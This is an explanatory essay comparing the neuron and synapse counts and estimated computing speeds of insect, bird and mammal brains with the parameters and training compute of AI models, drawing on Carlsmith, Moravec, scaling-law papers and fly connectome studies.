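# What the computing limits of animal brains imply about the scale at which AI models learn behaviour

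## What is being compared when a brain is set beside a trained network?

Animal brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple elements joined by connections of adjustable strength, and both learn largely by changing those strengths. Because of this likeness, AI forecasters often use animals as a yardstick. A honeybee has about a million neurons and can find its way home and learn which flowers are worth visiting, so forecasters might expect a program of similar size to do about as much. But "size" can mean how much a system stores, how fast it works, how many steps it takes in sequence, or how much computation went into its learning, and these don't necessarily increase together.

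### Neurons, synapses and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's axon, a thin fibre that branches and meets other neurons at connections called synapses. At a typical synapse, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike itself. The strength of this effect can change with experience. For the human brain, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, works with roughly 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or about 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Most neurons are quiet most of the time, and Carlsmith's preferred average is 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

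The artificial unit began as a drastic simplification of this cell. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that one could think of a neuron as a logic device that is either on or off (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, 2025). A modern unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces any negative total with zero. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

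The nearest counterpart of a parameter is a synapse, but casual comparisons often use neurons instead. Comparing a bee's million neurons with a model's million parameters matches cells with connections, and understates the size of the bee's brain by a factor of a thousand or more if bee neurons have roughly as many synapses as human ones. Even a synapse is only a rough match for a parameter. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, simply assumed that a synapse stores about one byte. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for the effect of one spike at one synapse, partly because the branches that receive a neuron's inputs may do some computing of their own.

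### What it costs to train a model and to run it

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A FLOP count is an amount, like litres, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, which is a rate, like litres per second.

Running a model means feeding an input through it and reading the output, with the parameters fixed. Training comes first and finds the parameters. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training therefore involves running the model an enormous number of times. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that trained on about 5 million games of Go.

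A short formula gives the cost for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. On the way forward through the network, each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice that. The online guide How To Scale Your Model, in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives the reason. Each layer of the network needs two backward calculations of the same size as the forward one: one to find how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and another to find how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the process can carry on to the layer before. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens

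training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A V100, a graphics chip that Carlsmith rates at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would need two weeks at full speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a large public database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent of full speed as typical of big runs, which would lengthen the job to between four and seven weeks. Running the finished model takes 2 billion FLOP per token, so the computation used in training would be enough to run it on 60 billion tokens.

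The figure of 20 billion tokens is based on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. For a billion parameters, they estimate 20.2 billion tokens and 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for a long time takes less compute to run than a large one trained briefly. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its training used nearly a hundred times the compute that the 20-to-1 ratio would give for the same number of parameters.

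The formula leaves out some computation. Transformers, the standard design for language models, also compare each token with earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model estimates that, for a network about 8,000 numbers wide, these comparisons account for most of the computation only beyond around 64,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters, so Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active blocks. Many image networks apply the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture, so the operations per picture far exceed twice the parameter count.

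### Storage, speed, serial depth and learning budget

Storage is the number of synapses or parameters, which can be adjusted to hold what a system learns. Speed is the number of operations per second while the system acts. A mixture-of-experts model has a lot of storage for its speed, since it doesn't use most of its parameters on any given token. Moravec noted that the ratio of storage to speed also varies among ordinary machines. Audio and video processors do many instructions per second for each byte of memory, while an automatic data library holds many bytes for each instruction per second.

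Serial depth is the number of processing steps that must happen one after another before an output. A transformer's layers run in strict order. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that engineers can put different layers on different chips, but each chip still needs the output of the one before, so extra hardware does not shorten the chain. Depth is also fairly independent of storage. Kaplan and colleagues compared a wide network of 6 layers with a narrow one of 48, which by their formula for model size have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. The shallow network's prediction error came within 3 per cent of the deep one's. This is good evidence that depth matters little, within this range, for average success at predicting the next token, but much weaker evidence about tasks that need a long chain of steps. Many circuits can also lengthen the chain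 through recurrence, feeding their activity back into themselves so that the same neurons or units are used for several steps.

The learning budget is the total number of operations behind what a system has learned. For a model this is its training compute. For an animal the usual stand-in is lifetime compute, which is its brain's operations per second multiplied by the seconds it has lived. This measure is crude because it includes every operation the animal uses for acting and leaves out what evolution contributed. Two DeepMind language models show that systems with the same learning budget can differ widely in storage. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same training compute and the same 80 layers as Gopher, but more than four times as many tokens. The smaller model did better on nearly every test, scoring 67.6 per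 cent against 60.0 on a broad set of exam questions.

### A bee and a small language model

The same thing happens on a larger scale when one of the systems is an animal. If each of a bee's million neurons has about a thousand synapses, the bee has about a billion synapses, as many as the small language model above has parameters.

A brain and a trained network can also match in computing speed. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the human brain does, which works out at 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, a bee's brain would run at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the same speed as a billion-parameter model writing five tokens a second. But a summer worker bee lives for only about six weeks as an adult, or 3.6 million seconds, so it has about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP available for learning in that time. Training the model took about three thousand times as much.

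| Quantity | Honeybee (rough) | Model with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10⁹ synapses | 10⁹ parameters |
| Speed | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at five tokens per second |
| Serial depth | at most about 1,000 steps per second | 30 to 240 layers per second at five tokens per second |
| Learning budget | 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in six weeks | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The entry for the bee's serial depth is based on Moravec's remark that a neuron can produce about 1,000 pulses per second, and the model's is based on designs with 6 to 48 layers. All of the bee's figures are uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range for the human brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the bee's figure is equally uncertain, the model's learning budget was between about 30 and 300,000 times the bee's, with the same storage.

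### From Moravec's charts to 2020

Moravec was making comparisons of this kind by the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an early estimate of about 10¹² operations per second for the brain, when AI researchers' computers could perform a million. By 1998, scaling up from the retina, he put the figure for the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He charted animals and computers by speed and memory, and expected cheap machines with the power of a human brain in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy returned to the question. Carlsmith's report estimated the computing power needed to run a system as capable as the brain, and a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, drew on it to forecast when developers could afford to train one.

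### Three claims about brains and models

The existence-proof argument is that if a brain of a given size does something, a model of that size can do it too. Carlsmith illustrates this with a bridge. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in the old bridge knows that 100,000 are enough for a new one, but not how to lay them. Carlsmith makes the same reservation about brains, whose software may be very hard to create. For a neural network, "can" may mean only that some setting of the parameters would do the job, or it may mean that training would find such a setting, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Cotra relied on a similar comparison in arguing that vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor checked this on few-shot image classification, in which the learner must sort pictures into new categories after a handful of examples,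 and found both performance and compute roughly comparable.

The fact that no brain of a given size does something is much less useful as evidence that a model of that size cannot, because it does not show how little computation a better design could manage with. Moravec's account of AI's slow decades still leans towards this inference. In *Power and Presence* (1998) he wrote that AI programs had been stuck at "insect brainpower", a million instructions per second, and that machines began to read text and drive across the country once the hardware improved. The label was loose. At Moravec's own conversion rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, a million instructions per second corresponds to only 1,000 neurons, a hundredth of what he gave a housefly.

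The claim that models will rank by compute because brains do is about order, so it could hold even if nobody knew how many FLOP a synapse is equivalent to. Moravec saw such an order in robot vision, where computers running a million instructions per second could track a white line, those running a hundred million could follow a road, and those running ten billion could find objects in clutter.

The meaning of all three claims depends on what "size" or "compute" measures. If size means storage, the argument from the bee is about models with a billion parameters, however long they are trained. If it means the learning budget, the argument is that 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of training is enough for everything a bee can do. A single V100 at full speed performs that much computation in about seven minutes.

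## How many neurons and synapses do insect, bird and mammal brains have?

The estimate of a billion synapses in a bee's brain came from multiplying a million neurons by a thousand synapses each. Both numbers were round guesses, but the neuron count is much easier to improve. Biologists can count the neurons in a brain by dissolving it, and have done so for hundreds of species. To count the synapses, they have to follow every fibre through a stack of microscope images, and they have finished only a few nervous systems, all small.

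### Counting nuclei in a dissolved brain

The older way to count neurons was to slice a brain, count the cells in some of the slices and scale up by volume. The estimate is wrong if cells are more or less densely packed in the sampled parts than in the rest of the brain. In 2005, the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed the isotropic fractionator, which avoids this problem (Stolte, 2021, *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*). It turns the brain into a uniform soup, so that any drop is a fair sample of the whole.

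Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted the neurons in the brains of fruit flies and three species of mosquito. They stained each brain with a dye that marks every cell nucleus and an antibody that marks only neurons. They heated the brains in detergent and ground them with a tiny pestle, which burst the cells but left the nuclei whole. They put a drop of the liquid on a glass chamber ruled into squares and counted the glowing nuclei under a microscope. Since each cell has one nucleus, they could find the number of cells by scaling up the count from a known volume to the whole sample. A fly's brain is so small that counts from single brains varied by about 25 per cent. Pooling three brains in each tube reduced this to 8 per cent.

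Researchers counted 199,380 neurons in the fruit fly brain, about 92 per cent of its cells. As a check, they separately counted neurons in the central brain and the optic lobes (which process vision) of other flies. The total was about 208,000, 4.5 per cent more than the whole-brain count. In mammals, according to *All brains are made of this*, the fractionator gives results similar to those from counting cells in brain slices.

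### Tracing every neuron in a fly

A connectome includes the synapses as well, and takes far more work. For *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), Berg, Beckett and colleagues imaged the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly with seven electron microscope systems over 13 months. The images form a block of 160 trillion cubes, each 8 nanometres across. An image-recognition network traced each neuron by starting from a point inside the cell and filling outwards until it reached the edges. Other software looked for synapses, and people then spent an estimated 44 person-years correcting the neurons' shapes. The version published in *Cell* in 2026 reports a total of 166,700 neurons, of 11,710 types.

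The number of synapses depends on what one counts. The software found 46 million sites where a neuron releases its chemical signal and 312 million where another neuron receives it, or about seven receiving sites per release site on average. Roughly a fifth of these detections were false, but the software also missed about a fifth of the real sites, so the total should be close. A bigger problem is that only 40.1 per cent of the connections have both ends on neurons that the team had checked. That share of the 312 million is 125 million, which is the number of synaptic connections that *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports for the finished map. Several synapses often join the same two neurons, so if each connected pair counts once, the fly has 25.6 million connections.

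The two methods give very different neuron counts for the fly. Berg and colleagues found 141,780 neuron nuclei in the brain and nerve cord together, while Raji and Potter's figure for the brain alone is about 40 per cent higher. (The total of 166,700 also includes sensory fibres that enter from the rest of the body.) The connectome deserves more trust because it identifies cells one by one instead of scaling up a count from a drop, and its neuron counts match those in earlier maps of other flies. The review *Arthropod spatial cognition* still gives the fly around 100,000 neurons. Since published figures for one of the most closely studied insects differ by a factor of two, there is little reason to trust the second digit of a bee's neuron count.

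### Bees and ants

*Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a honeybee worker about 810,000 neurons and a male (drone) about 1,150,000. Another review, *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries*, puts the honeybee at 960,000. A housefly has about 340,000 and a cockroach 1.2 million, so the bee's count is not exceptional among insects. Some wasps have only about 10,000 brain cells or fewer. In one of these species, only 215 of the neurons have nuclei, so the fractionator, which counts nuclei, would miss nearly all of them.

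R. Keating Godfrey and colleagues at the University of Arizona adapted the fractionator to bees, wasps and ants, and counted brain cells in 32 species. Stolte reports that a small metallic green sweat bee had about 2 million cells per milligram of brain, a higher density than in any known bird or mammal brain. The human brain, with 86 billion neurons in about 1.4 kilograms, averages some 60,000 neurons per milligram. A desert harvester ant had only 400,000 cells per milligram, and about 90,000 in all. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that ants need fewer brain cells because they don't fly and depend more on scent than on vision.

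Cell counts can also differ widely within a species. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, counted brain cells in *Centris pallida*, a solitary desert bee. Females averaged 1.44 million and males 0.89 million, although their brains differed in mass by only about 12 per cent. About two thirds of the females' cells were in the optic lobes. These counts include cells other than neurons, but such cells made up only about a tenth of the total in the flies and mosquitoes. A million neurons is a reasonable guess for a bumblebee, based on its relatives.

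### Birds against monkeys

In birds, brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, used the fractionator to count neurons in 28 species, from the zebra finch to the emu, and counted those in the pallium separately from those in the striatum, cerebellum and brainstem. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Neuroscience News' *Study Gives New Meaning to the Term ‘Bird Brain’* reports two to four times as many when the comparison is with rodents.

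Parrots and songbirds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than primates do. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) puts the share at 55 per cent in parrots, 61 per cent in songbirds and about 19 per cent in primates. A rook's brain is about as big as a marmoset's but has more than three times as many pallial neurons. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium.

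"Primate-like" here means like a monkey. A raven has 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion, while a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. Not every bird comes close to a monkey, and a pigeon has only about 70 million, 17 times fewer than a raven. Güntürkün and colleagues doubt that such differences relate in any simple way to what the animals can do.

In the University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* (2016), Tecumseh Fitch, who co-authored the study, offers an explanation for why birds' neurons are so tightly packed. The mammalian cortex is a sheet of six layers that can gain neurons only by spreading sideways, so the neurons lie further apart and need longer, thicker fibres to connect them. Birds' neurons sit in clusters, and most are small and connect to near neighbours. This might mean that a bird's neuron also has fewer synapses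 than a monkey's, in which case neuron counts would overstate how much a bird's brain can store compared with a monkey's. The largest brain map so far by number of neurons is the male fly's connectome, so there is no complete map of a bird's brain to check this against.

Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues later compiled neuron counts for 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022). Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, about half as many as a goldcrest, a songbird that weighs less than 5 grams. In this larger sample, the best statistical model put monkeys, apes and the group that includes songbirds and parrots on a single curve relating brain mass to number of neurons. That makes the factor of two in the 2016 study seem less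 certain, but it doesn't affect the large pallial counts of ravens and macaws.

### Counts from worm to elephant

The mouse, macaque and elephant figures below, and the human cortical figure, come from fractionator counts that Herculano-Houzel's group made between 2006 and 2014.

| Animal | Neurons | Of these, in the pallium | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 (whole nervous system) | none | Measured: every neuron traced |
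| Fruit fly | 166,700 (brain and nerve cord) | none | Measured: connectome, Berg and colleagues |
| Honeybee worker | 810,000 to 960,000 | none | Published counts differ: *Arthropod spatial cognition*; *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* |
| Bumblebee | about 1 million | none | Estimated from other bees |
| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million | Measured: fractionator |
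| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Measured: fractionator, Olkowicz and colleagues |
| Macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | Measured: fractionator, Olkowicz and colleagues |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Measured: fractionator |
| Chimpanzee | – | 7.4 billion | Estimated from one hemisphere, Güntürkün and colleagues |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Measured in one animal: fractionator |
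| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | Measured: fractionator; total also in Januszewski and Jain |

At least one recent magazine article prints the human total as 86 million, which is about right for a golden hamster.

An animal's rank by neuron count depends on which part of the brain is counted. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human in its whole brain, but fewer than a chimpanzee in its cortex. Nearly all the elephant's other neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that mammals average 0.26 neurons in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex, for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 1.6 in parrots. A forecaster who matches AI models to animals by total neurons is therefore counting mostly cerebellar neurons in mammals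 but mostly pallial neurons in parrots.

### Cheaper neurons in birds

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. In these mammals, a brain with twice as many neurons uses about twice as much glucose.

Pigeons don't fit this pattern. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022), von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues gave pigeons a radioactive form of glucose and used a PET scanner to track where tissue took it up. In awake pigeons, a neuron used about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. If a raven's neurons use as little, its 2.2 billion neurons together use as much glucose as about 700 million mammalian neurons.

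von Eugen and colleagues think that bird neurons signal more efficiently, so that the saving involves no loss of function. The glucose figure alone can't establish this, because a neuron that fired less often would also burn less. The difference matters for any comparison with computers, since estimates of a brain's operations per second usually start from how often its neurons fire.

### How much does a synapse hold?

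Treating a synapse as one parameter assumes that the two hold similar amounts of information. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues tested how finely the brain sets a synapse's strength. In rat brain tissue, they compared pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable strengths, which is about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) per synapse and not far from the one byte, or 8 bits, that Moravec assumed.

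Computers often store a parameter as a 16-bit number, but engineers can usually round it to 8 bits, and sometimes to 4, without much harm. Training stores even less information in each parameter. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models could hold about 2 bits of fact per parameter. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues used random strings, which a model can only memorise, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

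On these figures, one synapse is equivalent to between 1.3 and 2.4 parameters. This probably overestimates the synapse, because 4.7 bits is the most its strength could store, whereas the figures for models measure information that they stored during training and that researchers could recover.

Brains can also store information in the choice of which neurons connect. A fly neuron has about 150 partners out of about 166,000 candidates. Specifying an arbitrary set of partners takes about 11.5 bits per partner, which is more than the synapse's strength can store. But much of a fly's wiring is not arbitrary. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of their fly's neurons to cell types in maps of other flies. Most of the layout is therefore common to the species, so an individual fly cannot have learned it.

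Two neurons can be joined by several synapses. In an artificial network, a single parameter covers everything one unit passes to another, so the closest match to a parameter count is the number of connected pairs of neurons. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulates the male fly's nervous system on this basis, with 25.6 million connections and one 18-bit weight for each. The weights take up about 58 megabytes, and the simulation runs in real time on one inexpensive chip. The model is simplified, with frozen weights and the same delay at every synapse. In a living neuron, two synapses from the same partner may sit on different branches and have different effects, so the number of pairs is better read as a lower limit on the equivalent number of parameters.

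### Is a bee a billion parameters?

Some people who follow AI half-jokingly equate a billion parameters with one bee. This is based on an estimate of about 170,000 neurons in the honeybee's mushroom bodies, reduced to 140,000 in case the count was too high and multiplied by 7,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 980 million synapses. But the figure of 7,000 comes from the human brain. The justification for using it is that mice have a similar ratio, which is some reason to apply it to other mammals but hardly any reason to apply it to insects.

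The fly gives a better ratio. Dividing its 125 million synapses by its neurons gives about 750 each, and an earlier map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections, gives 840. The number of release sites works out at fewer than 300 per neuron. Applying the fly's ratios to the honeybee changes the answer a good deal:

| What is counted | Per fly neuron | Bee's mushroom bodies (140,000 neurons) | Whole bee brain (810,000 neurons) |
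|---|---|---|---|
| Connected pairs | 154 | 22 million | 125 million |
| Synapses with both ends on a checked neuron | 750 | 105 million | 610 million |
| All receiving sites detected | 1,870 | 260 million | 1.5 billion |
| For comparison: the human ratio | 7,000 | 980 million | 5.7 billion |

Using the fly's figure of 750, the mushroom bodies equal about a ninth of a bee in the joke's units. Counting connected pairs instead gives about a forty-fifth. The whole brain has 610 million synapses, which is not far from a billion. The joke's figure is nearly right for the whole bee because it was calculated with too few neurons and too many synapses.

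Which column to use depends on the comparison. The mushroom bodies store learned associations, so their column is reasonable for studying what a bee can learn about flowers. It is a poor choice for comparing bees with vision models, because it leaves out the optic lobes, where bees do early image processing, while a vision model's parameter count includes the layers that do this work.

The fly's ratio of synapses to neurons may be too low for a bee. A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre. That is twelve times the volume of the block of images that held the fly's brain and nerve cord, but the bee has only about five times as many neurons as the fly, so each neuron has more room for branches and synapses. If the bee's brain has as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the fly's tissue, the bee has 1.5 billion by the stricter count and 3.8 billion by the looser one. Only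 a bee connectome could show which way of scaling up is right. Until one exists, a model that matches a honeybee in storage could have from about a hundred million to about four billion parameters.

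## How many operations per second does a brain perform?

Forecasters estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work as a brain, because a brain does no arithmetic on decimal numbers and so has no FLOP/s rating of its own. The figure of 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a bee came from an estimate for the human brain, scaled down by the number of neurons. This scaling assumes that a bee's neuron takes as much computing to imitate as a human's. The human estimate is also very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which covers the literature mostly up to 2015, gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

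Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how much physical detail a computer would have to reproduce. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if a model of spiking neurons is enough, and 10²⁵ FLOP/s if the model must include the cells' metabolism.

### Four methods

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and considered four ways to estimate the answer. One of these, the mechanistic method, adds up the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send each other.

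The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose task a program can already do, and scales up the computation the program needs to the size of the whole brain. Moravec used the retina. Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ per second. Others have compared the visual cortex with image classifiers. Carlsmith gives all these estimates less weight, because the program may not do everything the tissue does, and the rest of the brain may work differently.

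The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and a law of physics to set an upper limit on its operations per second. The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts measures this in traversed edges per second, a rating of how quickly a supercomputer follows the links in a large network. It estimates that the brain performs at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second. The eight supercomputers in its comparison reached just under 2 × 10⁹ traversed edges per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. A brain with the same ratio would run at 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

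### The mechanistic formula

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic method. Its core is a sum of two terms:

running compute ≈ (synapses × firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions)

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. A firing decision is whatever a neuron does to turn its inputs into a spike or no spike.

The firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100. The lower rate reflects the limited energy available to neurons. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average only about 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, they would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13, more than the whole body uses.

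The low figure of 1 FLOP per synaptic event covers a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for computing how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated would take 40 FLOP.

The range for firing decisions is much wider, from 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. The low end assumes one simple operation, like that of a unit in an artificial network, every 10 milliseconds. A model by Eugene Izhikevich falls in the middle, at about 10,000 FLOP/s. It reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons with 13 operations per millisecond. The high end comes from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane and takes 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond.

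With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 10¹¹ neurons, each term comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human. The match between the two terms does not confirm either one, since Carlsmith did not work them out independently and rounded heavily. The full formula also includes learning and other kinds of signalling. Carlsmith guesses that learning takes no more than 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, because simple learning rules need only a few operations and many of the changes are slow. Other signals, such as the chemicals that spread between cells, are mostly slower or less precisely aimed than spikes, so they should add little.

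This is the main basis for Carlsmith's view that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough for a human. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

### From a fly to a human

The table applies the formula to four animals, using middling values of 0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per synaptic event and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The last column shows the results when these three inputs vary over Carlsmith's ranges and the neuron and synapse counts stay fixed. Nobody has counted the raven's synapses, so the table uses an assumed figure of about 3,000 per neuron, which is within the human range.

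| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Synaptic events, FLOP/s | Firing decisions, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP/s | Range, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁷ to 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁸ to 10¹² |
| Raven | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
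| Human | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

In the raven and the human, the two terms are about equal. In the insects, firing decisions make up about four fifths of the total, because insect neurons have fewer synapses. With these values, the two terms are equal at about 3,300 synapses per neuron, and a fly has about 750. An insect's total therefore depends mostly on the FLOP/s per neuron, which is the least certain number in the formula. A twofold error in the bee's synapse count would change its total by about a quarter at most, while the range for firing decisions covers a factor of 10,000.

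The firing rate is also doubtful for insects, because it comes from the energy budget of the human cortex. If bee neurons averaged five spikes per second, the synaptic term would rise to 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and become the larger of the two. Carlsmith also mentions that certain neurons in invertebrates and early sensory systems release their chemical signal continuously, in amounts that follow the cell's voltage, rather than only when they spike. A computer would have to update such synapses at every time step. If all of a bee's synapses worked this way, one operation per synapse per millisecond would come to 10¹² FLOP/s.

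The estimate for the raven may instead be too high, because bird neurons use little glucose, which may mean that they fire less. Cutting the firing rate to a third would lower the estimate from 4 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The range for firing decisions is so wide mainly because of dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs. In the simplest models, dendrites just pass signals to the cell body, which adds them up, but real dendrites can combine signals on the way. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes experiments in which dendrites could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single artificial unit cannot do. It also covers a 2003 study by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who found that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, the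 main excitatory cell of the cortex, takes a network of at least two layers. The first layer represents the dendrites and the second the cell body. The two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in the neuron's response, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer.

Beniaguev, Segev and London give a much higher estimate of a neuron's complexity in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), which reprints a 2021 study. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict well. One with seven layers of 128 channels each scored 0.99 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

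The complexity came largely from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring inputs strengthen one another. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

The seven-layer network has about 9.2 million parameters and uses each of them once per millisecond. At two FLOP per use, one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and a human brain 2 × 10²¹. At the same rate per neuron, a bee's brain would need 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, twenty times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a human's.

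Carlsmith took the result seriously but doubted that it shows what a neuron contributes to the brain's work. Beniaguev and colleagues regarded the size of their network as an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller one. They also required it to predict every spike and the cell's voltage very precisely, and the brain may not need such precision. And a system that takes a lot of computing to imitate, such as a hurricane, need not be doing much useful computing itself.

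Carlsmith makes a similar point with the V100 graphics chip. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at each of its billion clock ticks per second. That would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can deliver.

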